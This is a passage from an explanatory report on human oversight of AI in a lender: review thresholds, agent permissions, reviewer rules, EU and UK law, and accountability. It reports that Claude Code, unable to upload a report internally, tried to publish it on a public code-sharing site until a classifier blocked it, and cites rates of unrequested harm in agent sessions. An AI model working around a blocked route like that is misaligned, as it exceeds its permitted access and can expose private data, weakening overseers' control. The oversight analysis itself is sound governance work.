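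The grid is quick to use and makes managers discuss detectability, which they might otherwise forget. But it is partly circular, because the AI's influence depends partly on how much people add to the decision, and managers then use that influence to decide how much people should add. The lender avoids this by ranking its systems by harm alone. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate the scheme with three examples but don't test it. The grid also doesn't measure whether the person improves the decision, and a person who looked at every loan at the lender might not improve the decisions.

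### The review threshold

The lender needs a *review threshold*, the estimated probability of error above which a case goes to a reviewer. It can calculate one from five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong. For a recommended loan, this is the chance that the applicant will default. For a recommended refusal, it is the chance that the applicant would have repaid.
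- *L* is the loss from a wrong decision (€1,500).
- *k* is the cost of a review (€15).
- *c* is the catch rate (50%).
- *f* is the false-override rate (2%).

Without review, the expected cost of a case is *pL*. With review, it is

*k* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fL*.

The first term is the reviewer's time, the second is the errors the reviewer misses, and the third is the sound recommendations the reviewer overturns. Review pays when this total is less than *pL*. Rearranging and dividing by *L* gives *pc* > *k*/*L* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

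***p* > (*k*/*L* + *f*) / (*c* + *f*)**

For the lender, this is (0.01 + 0.02) / (0.50 + 0.02), or 5.8%. If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, it rises to 13.6%. The risk committee also sees a less favourable case, in which the catch rate is 25%, the false-override rate is 10%, and the result is 31%.

The monthly totals show what happens if the lender ignores the threshold.

| Policy | Wrong decisions | Cost of wrong decisions | Cost of reviewing | Total |
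|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 400 | €600,000 | €0 | €600,000 |
| Review every application | 392 | €588,000 | €150,000 | €738,000 |
| Review the 1,000 least certain | 316 | €474,000 | €15,000 | €489,000 |

Reviewing everything is the most expensive policy, and it only reduces the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 392. The reviewers correct 200 of the system's 400 mistakes but add 192 of their own by overturning 2% of the 9,600 sound recommendations. Reviewing only the least certain tenth of recommendations leaves fewer wrong decisions for a tenth of the work. Kandikatla and Radeljić could argue that a loan officer with full responsibility would do better than a reviewer with 15 minutes. The officer might, but would have to do much better, and the lender would have to pay for the extra time.

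False overrides matter more here than reviewers' wages. If reviews were free, the threshold would still be 3.8%. Among the 9,000 more certain applications, only 2.2% of recommendations are wrong on average, so reviewing the whole group would do more harm than good even if it were free.

If each wrong decision cost €15,000 instead of €1,500, the threshold for reviewing an application would fall only to 4.0%, because overturning a sound recommendation would also cost ten times as much. At the original stakes, halving the false-override rate to 1% would have about the same effect, lowering the threshold to 3.9%. A lender with more at stake should therefore invest in better reviewers before paying for more reviews.

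A threshold is also more precise than a fixed number of cases. The 1,000 least certain applications have an average error rate of 20%, but the rate may be much lower among the most certain few hundred of them. If 200 had an error probability of only 4%, reviewing them would cost the lender about €2,800 a month more than it saved. The number of cases above 5.8% will vary from month to month, and the reviewers' time is limited. The lender therefore sends them every case above the threshold, starting with the least certain, and considers hiring another reviewer if the queue is longer than they can handle.

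### What the formula leaves out

**Unequal losses.** A bad loan usually costs a lender more than a lost customer, but the formula uses the same loss for every wrong decision. If *M* is the loss from overturning a sound recommendation, the threshold becomes (*k* + *fM*) / (*cL* + *fM*). If wrongly lending costs €2,500 and wrongly refusing costs €500, the lender should review recommended loans when the chance of error is above 2%, but recommended refusals only when it is above 22%.

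This may be the best policy for the lender's profits, but it gives refused applicants the fewest second looks. Most of the harm of a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant, who may lose a house or pay more elsewhere, and the €500 includes none of that harm. The lender should at least estimate the applicant's loss and recalculate the threshold with it. The estimate will be rough, but leaving the loss out treats it as zero.

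**Fairness between groups.** A single threshold can treat groups differently. Young applicants with short credit histories will often be above it, so they will wait longer for an answer. Using a separate catch rate for each group creates a worse problem. If reviewers caught only a tenth of the errors that affect self-employed applicants, the threshold for that group would rise to 25%, and fewer of them would get a review. The calculation correctly gives poor reviews little value, but the lender ought to retrain the reviewers rather than review fewer of these applicants.

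**Rights to a human decision.** EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. An applicant's right to have a human review a refusal doesn't depend on whether the review saves money, but the lender can still use the formula to estimate what honouring that right would cost. Reviewing one of the 9,000 more certain cases costs the lender about €28 more than it saves, on average, so 300 requests a month would cost roughly €8,300. The true figure is probably lower, because people who know the system has made a mistake are more likely to request a review.

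**Badly estimated probabilities.** The lender sees only the model's estimate of *p*, which may be least accurate where the model is most wrong. A model that misreads a self-employed applicant's income can assign a very low chance of error to its mistaken answer. Suppose it assigns a 3% chance of error to 500 applications when the true figure is 10%. All 500 bypass the reviewers, and the lender loses €16,500 a month that reviews would have saved. The control unit can compare estimated and actual error rates for loans the lender has granted. It has no such record for refusals, so it needs to send some confident refusals to a reviewer at random, even though each of these reviews is expected to cost more than it saves.

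These omissions are reasons to depart from the threshold in specific cases, which the policy can list. They don't justify going back to reviewing every decision, which would cost more and leave the self-employed with the same poor reviewers.

### Agents, which act

The calculation so far assumes that the system only recommends actions and that somebody can intervene before they happen. An *agent* is software that plans a task and carries it out in several steps, for example by searching files, updating a database and making a payment. Most new agents use a language model to choose the steps. An agent's mistake may take effect before anyone notices it.

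In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched guidance for organisations that use AI agents, and it revised the guidance in May. The guidance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its *autonomy*, how far it can choose its own steps. A single scale of autonomy would combine the two. Even an agent that follows a fixed procedure can do a lot of harm if the procedure includes making payments. An agent that plans freely but can only read files can't damage them, although it might leak what it reads.

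The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent works, whatever its abilities. IMDA adapts the essay's levels into four arrangements, ordered from least to most autonomous. In the first, the agent proposes actions and a person approves each one. In the second, the two work together and the agent asks before significant steps. In the third, the agent asks only before critical steps or after a failure. In the fourth, a person only observes and may audit the work later.

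IMDA recommends limiting an agent's action-space through "least privilege", which means giving the agent only the tools and data its task requires. Permissions should expire, the agent should not be able to pass them on, and they should not exceed those of the person who authorises the agent. IMDA also prefers limits enforced by software to limits written in the agent's instructions. An agent without the password to the payroll database can't open it, even if the agent ignores or loses track of an instruction not to.

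Some steps still need a person's approval. IMDA's list includes high-stakes decisions; irreversible actions, such as deleting data or making payments; and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, such as a price above which the agent must ask for approval. If nobody is available to approve a step, or no rule covers it, the agent should not take it.

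Dayos, an automation company whose experience IMDA describes, applied similar criteria to requests to its IT department. It scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
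| 30% | Failed connections, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

The last row gives the option of not using an agent at all, which discussions of autonomy often overlook. The first row is more debatable, because reversing an action doesn't always reverse its consequences. Access is easy to revoke, but whoever receives it can copy files before anyone revokes it.

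Payments need limits on amounts as well. Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources chooses which records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against these terms and blocks any that break them. The agent receives only reference numbers, never salaries or bank details. The cap limits the possible loss, but the agent could still pay the wrong people within that total.

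These examples show that such limits are practical. They are weaker evidence that the limits prevent harm, because they describe how companies set up their controls but not how often the agents went wrong.

### How people supervise agents

Data from 2026 suggests that people pay little attention when they have to approve every step an agent takes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to require approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. But 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests or exempted a whole class of commands from approval.

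Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 testers hired through a research firm. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what behaviour it was measuring. During each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. (The match with the lender's threshold is a coincidence.) Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a program that checks each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

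Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the classifier the default. It doesn't report the share of safe commands that the classifier blocked in this experiment, which is the equivalent of a false-override rate. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer would. That is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

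In real use, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm.

People seem to be more critical when they see more of the task at once. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of them probably just wanted a different plan, but the threshold formula also suggests why larger units are better to review. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error. Each step is far below the lender's 5.8% threshold, but the chance of at least one error in the whole task is 18%. Reviewing the plan or the result once, carefully, is more useful here than quickly approving each of the 20 steps.

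Experienced users of Claude Code appear to have moved from approving individual steps to watching the work and intervening. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of earlier Anthropic research, the use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users.

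A check at the end comes too late for a step that nobody can undo. The formula with unequal losses gives a very different result here than for loans, because refusing an agent's request usually causes only a delay. Suppose a wrong irreversible step costs €15,000, a needless refusal costs €15, and an approval takes one minute, which costs €1. Even if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of wrong steps and refuses 2% of correct ones, requiring approval saves money on average when the chance of error is above 0.06%. If the wrong step would cost only €15 to undo, that threshold rises to 56%.

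High stakes justify asking a person for approval when a mistaken refusal would do little harm. This is usually true of an agent's payments, but usually not of loan decisions. The requests must also be few. If the agent asks 50 times about trivial steps, the person may be catching only 5% of bad requests by the time an important one arrives.

Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action creates friction without necessarily making agents safer, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from this conclusion, but its own evidence and IMDA's advice both support it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

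### Permissions for the lender's agent

Suppose the lender adds an agent to handle the paperwork around each loan. Its interaction policy sets the agent's permissions by type of action.

| Action | Who decides | Limit enforced by software |
|---|---|---|
| Read an applicant's file | The agent | Open applications only |
| Ask for a missing document | The agent | Standard wording, at most two messages per application |
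| Correct an address | The agent | The old address stays on file |
| Write to an applicant in its own words | A loan officer approves each message | The agent cannot send messages itself |
| Pay out a loan | A loan officer approves each payment | Only the sum and account in the signed contract; daily total no higher than the contracts awaiting payment |
| Change the model, the review threshold or its own permissions | Not available to the agent | No access |

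Payments have both an approval and a limit because the officer who approves them may catch few errors. The daily total matters because software can repeat a mistake much faster than a person. An agent that pays one borrower twice may pay every borrower twice that morning, and each payment would look normal to an officer who checks them one at a time.

The agent also needs a safe response to failure. When Claude Code couldn't upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. Working around an obstacle is often useful, but a lender's agent might do it by sending a customer's pay slip in an unprotected email. If a permitted route fails, the agent has to stop and leave the case for a loan officer.

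A new tool or a higher limit can make the agent more dangerous even if the model stays the same. The lender therefore treats either as a material change, which needs the control unit's approval before it takes effect.

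## Writing the rules for human review and override

The lender has a rule for which loan applications go to a reviewer, but its draft policy has only one sentence on what the reviewer does: "Outputs are subject to human review." In *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*, two American lawyers, Loring and Baptista (2026), examine an almost identical sentence that they find in policies, contracts and vendors' replies. They point out that the sentence may be accurate, but a reader still can't tell who reviews the output, what that person sees, how long they have, or whether they can reject it without penalty. They separate the stated control from the mechanism that makes it work and from the evidence that it worked, and the lender so far has only the stated control.

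The mechanism also needs an aim. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three, from easiest to hardest: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and correcting wrong outputs while leaving right ones alone. The lender needs the third, because false overrides can cancel the gain from catching errors. If a new rule raised the catch rate from 50% to 60% but also raised the false-override rate from 2% to 5%, reviewers would catch 20 more errors a month and overturn 24 more sound recommendations. The lender's monthly gain from review would fall from €111,000 to €105,000.

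### The precedent in banking

Under Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, banks that use their own credit models to calculate capital requirements must document when staff may override a model's inputs or outputs and who approves the overrides. They must also analyse how the affected loans perform. Article 174(e) requires them to complement statistical models with human judgement, especially by considering information the models leave out.

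The ECB expects a bank's policy to list every permitted justification for an override, and to limit both the size of an override and the share of borrowers affected. Staff record each override with its reasons and the ratings at every stage. The bank compares the ratings' accuracy before and after overrides, and sorts the overrides by cause, since a recurring cause may belong in the model. If overrides don't consistently improve accuracy, the bank should tighten its rules.

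These rules concern a borrower's rating, while the lender's reviewers decide on the loan itself. Most of the scheme still transfers well, but the cap on the number of overrides does not. At the assumed rates, the reviewers override 116 of 1,000 recommendations a month, and 100 of those overrides are right. In the less favourable case that the risk committee also sees, they override 130, and only 50 are right. These totals are so close that the lender could hardly use a cap to distinguish good reviewers from bad ones, so it treats an unusual number of overrides as a reason to read the files.

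The ECB also wants banks to be stricter about overrides that improve a rating than about those that worsen it. This is prudent for a bank's capital, but at the lender it would make a wrongful refusal harder to correct than a wrongful loan. The lender therefore applies the same grounds to overrides in both directions.

### Who may review

A reviewer at the lender must have decided loans without the system, must not have sold the loan in question, and must answer to a manager who has no lending target. The last condition exists because a person who is formally allowed to disagree may still have strong reasons not to. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has similar expectations when it audits organisations. According to its *Human review*, reviewers need suitable qualifications, training and independence, and should be able to influence senior decisions.

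The rules require experience because the staff who resisted wrong risk scores at the Allegheny County hotline had learned the job before the tool arrived. This requirement will be harder to meet each year, as fewer people remember lending without a model. New reviewers therefore train on 100 old loans, deciding each one unaided and then learning straight away whether the borrower repaid. Such feedback is the most promising part of training, though its effect is uncertain in the studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined. The old loans include no refused applicants, so the training can't teach reviewers to recognise a wrongful refusal.

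### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The reviewer reads the application and its documents and records a provisional decision before the screen shows the system's recommendation. This order should prevent the reviewer from reading the file in search of reasons to agree with the recommendation.

Researchers call such devices *cognitive forcing functions*. They interrupt automatic acceptance by holding back information or by making people commit to a judgement first. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that these functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in tasks with a single decision. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

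That failure is worrying for the lender because predicting violence is more like predicting default than many laboratory tasks are. Judging first could also backfire. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment mostly ignored good advice, and a banker who has already decided may be even less willing to take it. The lender therefore requires a separate ground for any override, so the reviewer can't overturn a recommendation merely because it differs from the provisional decision.

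The provisional decisions also give the lender evidence of automation bias, because they record what the reviewer would have decided without the machine. The control unit can see if a reviewer often abandons a correct decision after seeing a wrong recommendation.

### Explanations and warnings

Many organisations add an explanation to each recommendation to improve review, but *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

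The lender shows explanations that a reviewer can check quickly. For example, a line might state that the model counted €1,900 of monthly income and link to the bank statement it used. Checking that line takes a minute and would expose the misread incomes of self-employed applicants. A list of the model's weights doesn't help, because the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. Research on data analysis supports giving reviewers explanations they can check. Users became better at checking and steering an AI's work when software broke it into steps and assumptions they could edit.

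Warnings are even easier to add, but the closest evidence suggests that they do little. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who were warned about the generic system followed it as often as others followed the fair system. No group used the generic system without a warning, so the experiment can't rule out a small effect. The lender's screen still shows a warning because adding one takes no effort, but the policy doesn't count it as a safeguard.

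A more demanding remedy is to make reviewers think about how the system could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier study in which this significantly reduced over-reliance compared with standard explanations. People often found the most effective remedies frustrating or cumbersome. That hardly matters in an experiment, but a reviewer who has to answer the same question hundreds of times a month will soon settle on a stock answer.

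### Time per file

Each file gets 15 minutes, and nobody reviews more than 20 a day. With 20 working days a month, two reviewers can handle 800 files, so the lender has to train a third person to cover the other 200 and any absences.

The policy must also specify what happens when there are too few reviewers, because otherwise they will just read faster. Suppose one of the two reviewers falls ill, leaving enough time to give only 500 of the 1,000 files the full 15 minutes. If reviewers rush through all 1,000 in half the time and catch a quarter of the errors instead of half, review gains the lender €43,500. If they give 500 files the full time and skip the rest, it gains €55,500, even if errors are spread evenly among the files. Rushing is better only if the catch rate stays above 29%. The lender therefore keeps the 15-minute reviews and starts with the least certain cases. If a file has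 waited five working days, the lender follows the system's recommendation and records that nobody reviewed the file.

The limit of 20 is a guess. Testers of Anthropic's programming agent refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but approving a command takes seconds and reading a loan file takes much longer. The ICO asks only for a "manageable caseload". *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) lists the lack of provisions on the duration of oversight among the gaps in the EU's AI Act. An organisation has to choose a figure and then check whether the catch rate falls late in the day.

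### Grounds and reasons

The lender permits an override on four grounds:

1. A fact that the model used is wrong or out of date.
2. A document or a telephone call reveals a relevant fact that the model does not use.
3. The control unit has listed the applicant's situation as one that the model handles badly.
4. The reviewer has another reason, and a second reviewer agrees with it.

A reviewer can't override the model because an applicant seems unreliable, or because of something the model has already weighed, such as a short credit history. Without this rule, reviewers could overrule a fair system to choose the type of applicant they liked, as some of the Joint Research Centre's participants did. The ECB similarly says that bank staff should limit overrides to relevant information that the model doesn't capture well. It adds that a bank should rely more on its model when the model is based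 on more data, which is another reason for a lender with 10,000 applications a month to keep the grounds for override narrow.

Where the first ground applies, the reviewer corrects the fact and runs the model again before deciding. The correction has to carry through to related figures. If income is corrected upward, for example, the share of income spent on debt has to come down.

The fourth ground is open-ended because experienced reviewers sometimes notice that something is wrong before they can say which rule it breaks. Without it, they would have to accept a recommendation they distrust or give a false reason for overriding it. If more than a tenth of overrides use the fourth ground, the list is probably missing a ground, and the control unit revises it.

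The rules also require reviewers to give a reason when they agree with the system. The ICO expects organisations to log overrides with reasons, but if only overrides need a reason, agreeing becomes the fastest way to clear a file. At the lender, reviewers complete the same short form for either decision, naming the fact most likely to be wrong and the document they checked it against. If the form takes a minute, it costs €1,000 a month, which is two-thirds of the value of correcting one more error. Nobody seems to have measured whether such a form increases the share of errors that reviewers catch. But it does leave evidence of the review, whereas Loring and Baptista observe that a bare approval may not show what the reviewer looked at or why they accepted the recommendation.

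### Second opinions and escalation

A second reviewer reads the file if the first one asks, if the override rests on the fourth ground, or if the file is among the one in twenty agreements that the lender picks at random. The random picks stop reviewers from avoiding a colleague's scrutiny by agreeing with the system. At the assumed rates, they add about 44 files and €660 a month. The second reviewer does not see the first one's decision, for the same reason that the first reviewer does not start with the system's decision.

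Banks use a similar check where ratings depend mainly on judgement. The ECB wants different analysts to rate the same representative sample of borrowers independently, and the bank to compare the results with limits set in advance. However, agreement between two reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. If both consider self-employed people unreliable, they will wrongly refuse the same applicants.

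If the two readers disagree, the head of the review team decides and records why. Nobody in the loan department can reverse the result.

A reviewer who suspects a fault in the system reports it directly to the control unit the same day, without going through a manager in lending. Loring and Baptista mock an escalation path that ends with someone who can't suspend the system as "the route by which the problem becomes stationary". The lender avoids this problem because its path ends with the head of the control unit, who can stop recommendations for a whole group. The unit also counts how often each ground appears on the forms, to find faults that no single reviewer would notice.

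A reviewer may be at fault instead. The ICO expects organisations to have a process for re-reviewing decisions, and gives the example of a single "rogue human reviewer". The lender reopens that reviewer's past files, both refused loans and granted loans it has not yet paid out.

### What the applicant is told

The applicant often knows about a mistake that no reviewer could find, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, but a vague refusal letter gives them no reason to report it. The lender's letter therefore states that software recommended the decision, whether a person reviewed it, which facts counted most, and how to correct them or have a person look again. A reviewer who has not seen the case before handles each request.

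The letter has to be accurate about human involvement in the decision. "Our team has carefully considered your application" is false for nine applications in ten, and it may discourage the applicant from asking for a review. The letter also has to give reasons the applicant can use. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a complicated formula isn't enough.

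### What the law counts as human involvement

Four sets of rules give tests that a lender's policy may have to pass, depending on where it does business.

| Rules | What counts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent, trained and supported people with authority, who can understand, disregard, reverse and stop the system | Duties for credit assessment start on 2 December 2027 |
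| GDPR, Article 22, with the SCHUFA ruling | A person whose judgement, and not just an automated score, determines the result | In force; reform under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement", taking account of how far the decision rests on profiling | In force |
| California's rules on automated decision technology | A person who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | In force since 1 January 2026; organisations already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 |

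An amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for credit assessment, employment and similar uses from August 2026, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, who supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes enabling them to remain aware of automation bias and to stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, who uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", support them, and tell applicants about the system. An organisation that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name also counts as a provider, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The lender built its own model, so it has both sets of duties.

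Requiring awareness of bias is odd, given how little the warned professionals changed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A workplace that rewards speed would be one such context. It is also unclear how anyone would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that no clear standard exists for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised the bias.

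Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The recitals name the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision covered by this right, so the lender needs an exception for every refusal among the 9,000 applications that no reviewer sees.

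SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. An organisation therefore can't rely on having a person at the final step if that person nearly always does what the score suggests.

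The Court did not say what counts as too strongly, and a proposed reform of Article 22 may not settle the question. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the change appeared to be missing from the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before the two could negotiate.

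The EU's new consumer credit directive also gives consumers the right to ask for a person to review a credit assessment that involved automated processing, even if it was not fully automated. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced the UK version of Article 22 of the GDPR. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The ICO confirms that all of the Act's data protection provisions are in force.

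California's test is the easiest to apply because each part can be checked against a reviewer's screen and job description. An organisation that passes it does not have to notify people about the technology or let them opt out, so it has a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do. The rules cover decisions about loans, but California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, so in practice the rules matter more to employers than to most consumer lenders.

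None of these tests directly measures whether the reviewer improves the decision. Reviewers who override 130 recommendations and are wrong about 80 of them might look more independent to a court than reviewers who override 116 and are wrong about 16. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A policy can give reviewers those means and satisfy the law, yet still lead to worse loan decisions than the system would make alone.

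### Rewriting the sentence

The sentence "Outputs are subject to human review" would not show compliance with any of these rules. It does not establish that the reviewer has the competence and authority the AI Act requires, or that the reviewer looks at anything besides the output, as California's test requires. The sentence would be true even if the reviewer approved every score in a few seconds, and the lender's decisions could then still count as fully automated in the EU and the UK.

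Loring and Baptista suggest checking a control for eight elements: what triggers it, who acts, with what information and authority, at what point, what record they leave, what happens if something goes wrong, and how the organisation learns from it. With these supplied, the lender's sentence becomes a paragraph:

> If the estimated chance of error is above 5.8%, a trained reviewer with no lending target decides the application before we write to the applicant. The reviewer reads the file, records a provisional decision, and then sees the system's recommendation and the documents behind it. The reviewer may override the recommendation on the grounds listed in this policy, ask for more information, or refer the case to a colleague. Nobody in the loan department may reverse the reviewer's decision. Reviewers record what they checked, whether or not they agree with the system. If nobody has reviewed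 a file within five working days, the recommendation becomes the decision, and we say so in our letter. Applicants may ask for a review afterwards. The control unit examines the records every month and may require changes to the system, these rules, or the reviewers' training.

The list of grounds for override is the weak point. A narrow list helps reduce false overrides, but it also limits the reviewer's authority, and under Article 14 an overseer must be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation". The fourth ground addresses this by letting two reviewers together overturn any recommendation for any honest reason. A regulator might still object that one reviewer alone can't. The lender could then require a second reading without requiring the second reviewer's consent, though this would allow some more false overrides.

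The lender should not require its reviewers to make a minimum number of overrides to prove that they are independent. At €1,500 for each sound recommendation overturned, ten overrides a month made only to meet the minimum would cost €15,000, and some would deny loans to people who should have received them.

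## Naming who answers for each decision

The lender's policy now describes what a reviewer does, but it doesn't name anyone who must answer for a wrong decision. An *accountable person* is the named individual who must explain a class of decisions and bears the consequences of bad ones. Being accountable is different from doing the work and from being legally liable, which means that a court or regulator can punish someone or order them to pay.

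Suppose a reviewer fails to notice that a debt on an applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name, and the lender refuses the loan. The reviewer made the error, but the head of the review team may have to explain it, for example if the reviewer had 40 files to read that day. If the applicant sues, the defendant will normally be the lender.

Some forms of legal liability require little more than causing the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). A company can therefore owe compensation even if none of its employees did anything blameworthy, so having to pay does not give it a reason to find a culprit.

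### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control, because it describes what the machine will do. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

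No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The building's staff only switched the lift on, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would learn. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve blame. Since society will not give up such machines, it has to find another way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

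The argument is weaker for a lender than for a lift. The lender's model changes only when its developers update it, and any material change needs approval, so somebody has chosen the version in use. Matthias could reply that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, even after it stops learning. That is a fair point about single decisions, but a lender that makes 10,000 decisions a month can predict roughly how many will be wrong, and somebody can answer for accepting that number. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they guarantee nothing about a particular lift, but the manager of a large system has to rely on them.

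Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, objects that AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. In Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation, and would wrong them by dismissing the death. When a self-driving vehicle crashes, the engineers, testers, designers and users may all owe an explanation, and none of them is excused because others owe one too.

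Kiener's argument is persuasive about explanations, but it treats them separately from blame, and blame was Matthias's main worry. In practice, if nine people owe an applicant an explanation, the applicant may well get none, so the lender needs to name one person who must give it.

A third response is to welcome some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* defends this view for certain hard choices, which people could delegate to machines. Refusing a loan is rarely such a choice, and a lender that welcomed the gap would mostly be avoiding its own responsibility.

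### The moral crumple zone

If nobody settles in advance who answers for a decision, the blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology at the expense of its human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and operators had to infer its level from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

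In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and its autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor because of icing, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Much of the American coverage focused on the pilots.

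A loan reviewer is in a similar position, as the last person to handle the file and perhaps the only one named on it. Green had the same worry about human oversight policies.

Elish gives a counterexample in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and by the time the public heard of it, investigators had spent months on the causes. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when an accident is public at once and they visibly could have acted. Elish's evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and mostly concerns press coverage, so it cannot show how often companies or courts misplace blame.

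The idea also doesn't measure how much blame an operator deserves. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software drove. The safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. It is consistent to think both that she took too much of the blame and that she should have been watching the road.

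### Two conditions for human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define the control a person would need to be blamed fairly. Their account began with autonomous weapons, but they mean it to apply more widely. Like Manheim and Homewood, they think being in the loop is not enough, so they set two conditions.

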